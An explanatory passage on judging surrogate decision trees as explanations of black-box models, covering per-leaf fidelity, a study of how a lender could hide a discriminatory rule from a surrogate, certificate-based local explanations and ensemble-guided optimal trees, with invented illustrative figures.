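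### A tree with 95% fidelity and a leaf with 60%

Suppose a bank fits a tree of depth 2 to its network and compares the two on 1,000 new applications, with these invented results:

| Applicant | Second test | Tree's prediction | Applications | Network agrees | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | Debts over a third of income | Reject | 500 | 490 | 98.0% |
| Employed | Lower debts | Approve | 300 | 295 | 98.3% |
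| Self-employed | In business two years or more | Approve | 120 | 117 | 97.5% |
| Self-employed | In business under two years | Reject | 80 | 48 | 60.0% |
| All | | | 1,000 | 950 | 95.0% |

The last leaf holds 8% of the applicants and 32 of the 50 disagreements. Someone with a new business who reads the tree would expect a rejection, yet the network approves 40% of such applicants. The network must be using something the tree doesn't show to decide among them.

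Overall fidelity only loosely limits how many cases fall in leaves with low fidelity. If the tree and the model disagree on 5% of all cases, leaves with a fidelity of 60% or less can hold at most 0.05/0.40 = 12.5% of the cases, or one applicant in eight.

*Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (Nemecek, Pevny and Marecek, 2024) proposes judging a tree by the accuracy of its worst leaf, because people tend to read every leaf as a rule. The paper compares two trees of similar overall accuracy on the pol dataset. The worst leaf was right for 57.1% of the new cases that reached it in the CART tree and 86.5% in the paper's own tree.

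To get such trees, they changed the objective of Bertsimas and Dunn's mixed-integer model so that it maximizes the accuracy of the worst leaf. They also removed the variables for switching splits off, which they found led to invalid trees. With a maximum depth of 4 and at least 50 training cases per leaf, the worst leaf was about seven percentage points more accurate on average than in CART trees under the same limits. The solver was usually far from proving optimality after eight hours, so better trees may exist. Some leaves were still inaccurate. In one tree for the COMPAS data, the leaf for defendants under 23 with up to three earlier offenses predicted that they would reoffend, which was correct for only 60% of new cases.

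These figures measure accuracy against true labels. With the target's outputs as labels, the same program would maximize the lowest fidelity of any leaf. That score can mislead, as the bank's tree shows. If the bank removes the test of business age, all 200 self-employed applicants fall into one leaf that predicts approval. The network approves 149 of them, so the lowest fidelity rises from 60% to 74.5%, while overall fidelity drops only to 93.4%. But for the 80 applicants with new businesses, agreement falls from 60% to 40%. The score still improves because their leaf now includes the other 120 self-employed applicants, nearly all of whom the network approves.

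Fidelity estimates are also uncertain in small leaves. In a leaf with 80 cases, a measured fidelity of 60% has a margin of error of about 11 points. If the bank can generate 1,000 realistic applications from people with new businesses, it can run the network on them and reduce the margin to about three points.

Checking fidelity within parts of the data is an established practice. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists separate fidelity figures for each class and each rule. One overall figure can hide poor fidelity in part of the data. For example, Eshbaugh trained a network on the middle 80% of the income range to predict house prices in California, then fitted a linear surrogate to it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, fidelity was about 0.65 for middle and high incomes but only 0.29 for the lowest tenth.

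### A rule that the tree leaves out

Even good figures for every leaf can miss unfair treatment of a small group. Suppose a lender has a financial rule that 40% of applicants satisfy, but it also rejects everyone from a group that makes up 5% of applicants. Members of the group satisfy the financial rule as often as anyone else. A surrogate that has used up its permitted depth on the financial rule leaves out group membership, with these results:

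| Where agreement is measured | Fidelity |
|---|---|
| All applicants | 98% |
| Applicants whom the tree approves | 95% |
| Members of the excluded group | 60% |

An optimal tree can fail this way too, because its objective counts disagreements, and here there are few. The problem shows only in the last row, which nobody will calculate unless they think to look at that group.

Wilhelm and Zweig (2024), in *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI*, studied whether a lender could hide such a rule on purpose. For greedy surrogate trees that use Gini impurity, they proved in a simple setting that a dishonest lender can push the test for group membership far down the tree. They had expected the test to appear near the top if the lender rejected everyone in a group. If a regulator limits the tree's depth to keep it readable, the test may disappear.

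The result also undermines the common practice of treating the tests near a tree's root as the most important. In Wilhelm and Zweig's setting, an applicant must satisfy every condition, so all the conditions matter equally. But a tree has to test one of them first, and which one depends partly on the sample of applications. Optimal search does not settle the order either, as the four tied trees for the six cases showed.

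A regulator can easily detect total exclusion without a tree by comparing approval rates, which in the example are 40% for other applicants and zero for the excluded group. Wilhelm and Zweig warn that partial discrimination is harder to find, and that it can arise from poor training data without intent to deceive.

### When a faithful tree would be too large

For some models, no readable tree has high fidelity. One example is a model that outputs "yes" when an odd number of its 20 yes-or-no features are "yes". A tree needs 2²⁰ leaves, or about a million, to match it exactly. If all combinations of feature values are equally common, any tree of depth 19 or less agrees with the model only half the time, because every leaf contains equal numbers of both outputs.

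Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) argue in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* that many models of interest are too complex for a tree of manageable size to approximate well. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), which defends explanations of this general kind, acknowledges recent proofs that finding explanations that are both readable and exactly faithful is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models. Checking whether a finished tree matches the model can also be hard. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a program can quickly tell whether two single trees always give the same output, but the same check is NP-hard for a tree and an ensemble.

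*Context-Adaptive Inference* suggests accepting a larger surrogate and adding simpler aids, such as charts of how single features affect the output. Another option is to explain one decision at a time instead of describing the whole model.

### Explaining one decision without building the tree

Explaining a decision to a rejected applicant takes only one path of a surrogate tree. A tree of depth 30 can have a billion leaves, but no path in it has more than 30 tests. Blanc and colleagues use this to work out the path for one case without building the rest of the tree.

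The features on the path form what they call a certificate, which is unrelated to a solver's certificate of optimality. For a model f and a case x, a set of features C is a certificate with error ε if

P(f(y) ≠ f(x), given that y matches x on every feature in C) ≤ ε.

A certificate is a set of features such that the model nearly always gives the same output to inputs that share them. *Proofs as Explanations* (2025) describes taking certificates from the paths of a surrogate tree as a widely studied method, but a certificate obtained this way is only as accurate as the leaf it comes from. For example, "self-employed and in business under two years" has an error of about 40% as a certificate for rejection.

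Blanc and colleagues' program builds a certificate as follows:

1. Estimate how much fixing each feature would steady the model's output.
2. Add the feature with the largest effect to the certificate, and fix it at the value it has in this case.
3. Repeat with the remaining features until the path reaches a set length.
4. Run the model on random inputs that share the fixed values, and accept the certificate if the output almost always stays the same.

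To measure steadiness, the program redraws each feature at random with a small probability and records how often the output changes. The network described earlier flags a card payment when either the shop or the cardholder's phone is abroad, but not both. If the program redraws each feature with probability 0.2, each one flips with probability 0.1. The output changes when exactly one of the two locations flips, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the shop's location is fixed, only the phone's location matters, and the probability falls to 0.10. Fixing an irrelevant feature leaves it at 0.18. The program therefore picks one location first and the other next, after which the output never changes.

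An earlier method called Anchors repeatedly adds whichever feature makes the model's output most predictable. Neither location makes the output more predictable on its own, and Blanc and colleagues point out that Anchors may include every irrelevant feature on a rule like this. Their own method is also greedy, but its score can detect a feature that matters only in combination with another.

The guarantee assumes yes-or-no features and that every combination of their values is equally common. Many of the inputs the program tries may therefore be unrealistic, so a certificate may not hold for real applicants. The assumption also helps in the loan example, because drawing features independently breaks the link between the district and the other features. Changing the district alone never affects the network's decision, so the program has no basis for choosing it.

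The theorem also does not guarantee a short certificate. The certificate's size need not grow with the number of features, but one step of the proof limits the depth of a suitable tree to a multiple of C²/ε⁹, where C is now the average size of the smallest error-free certificate. At an error of 10%, 1/ε⁹ is a billion.

*Explaining Black-Box Classifiers by Implicitly Learning Decision Trees* (Lange, 2025) extends the approach to counterfactual explanations. These identify what would have to change for the decision to be different, so a rejected applicant may find them more useful than a certificate. The running time can grow exponentially with the number of changes needed, and Lange proves that no method can do much better in general. Rudin cautions that the smallest change may not be the easiest one for a particular person.

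### Replacing the model with an optimal tree

If a small tree predicts the true labels as well as the black box does, the bank can use the tree itself and no longer needs a surrogate. McTavish, Zhong and colleagues, in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*, use a black box to find such a tree quickly. They train a boosted ensemble and use it to make three guesses that narrow an exact program's search:

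- **Thresholds.** The program starts with the thresholds that the ensemble uses. It then removes the least important one and retrains the ensemble, repeating this until training performance drops.
- **Depth.** The user sets a maximum depth, usually between 2 and 5. A theorem gives a depth at which single trees are at least as flexible as the ensemble, such as 15 for 100 trees of depth 3, but this is a cautious upper limit.
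- **Lower bounds.** For any group of cases, the program assumes that no subtree can do better than the ensemble does on that group. Once a subtree does as well, the program stops looking for a better one.

The tree learns from the true labels, and the ensemble only guides the search. A wrong guess can make the result worse, but McTavish and colleagues prove that, with guessed lower bounds, the returned tree's objective exceeds the optimum by at most the share of cases that the ensemble gets wrong and the optimal tree gets right. If the ensemble misclassifies 100 of 1,000 cases and the optimal tree misclassifies 90 of those 100, the returned tree's objective is at most 10/1,000, or 0.01, above the optimum.

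Guessing thresholds saved the most time. One of the seven datasets had only nine features, but these became 53,890 yes-or-no features when the researchers kept every threshold. At depth 5, the exact programs GOSDT and DL8.5 ran out of time or memory on all seven datasets without the guesses. With them, GOSDT found a tree for the COMPAS data in half a second at depth 3 and another in 35 seconds at depth 5:

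| Maximum depth | Leaves | Accuracy on test data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 68.9% |
| 5 | 9 | 69.6% |

On these data the guided trees sometimes beat an ensemble of 100 trees on new cases. They were also smaller than OCTs from Bertsimas and Dunn's commercial software, with similar accuracy and running times. But a guided search no longer guarantees that its tree is optimal among all trees within the depth limit. A poor ensemble also leads to a poor tree, so the user should check the ensemble's accuracy first.

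McTavish and colleagues worked with tables of named features, where Rudin's argument is strongest. Their success does not show that a small tree could replace a network that classifies X-rays. Replacing a model also does not explain the decisions it has already made.

### What a surrogate report should state

Someone who publishes a surrogate tree can give readers most of what they need to judge it in a short table. For the bank's tree it might look like this, with invented figures for stability and the certificate:

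| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Held-out fidelity | 95.0% on 1,000 new applications |
| Baseline | 54.6%, from always predicting "reject" |
| Fidelity by leaf | 98.0% of 500, 98.3% of 300, 97.5% of 120 and 60.0% of 80 |
| Stability | Same root test in 18 of 20 trees fitted to fresh samples |
| Certificate of optimality | Yes, for depth 2 and the listed thresholds, on the training sample |

The tree removes about 89% of the disagreements left by a tree with no splits. The sizes of the leaves matter as much as their fidelity, because merging leaves can hide a group that the tree describes badly. The report should also give fidelity and approval rates for each group of particular concern.

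The more stable a surrogate tree is, the more weight readers can put on its particular tests. Mairhöfer and colleagues recommend comparing several kinds of surrogate and choosing the simplest stable one that performs about as well as the rest. If two very different trees have nearly the same fidelity, the report should show both.

Readers learn from the entry on the certificate whether a better tree of the same size might exist. If the program used local search or stopped early, the entry should describe the tree as the "best tree found" and include the lower bound on disagreement, if there is one.
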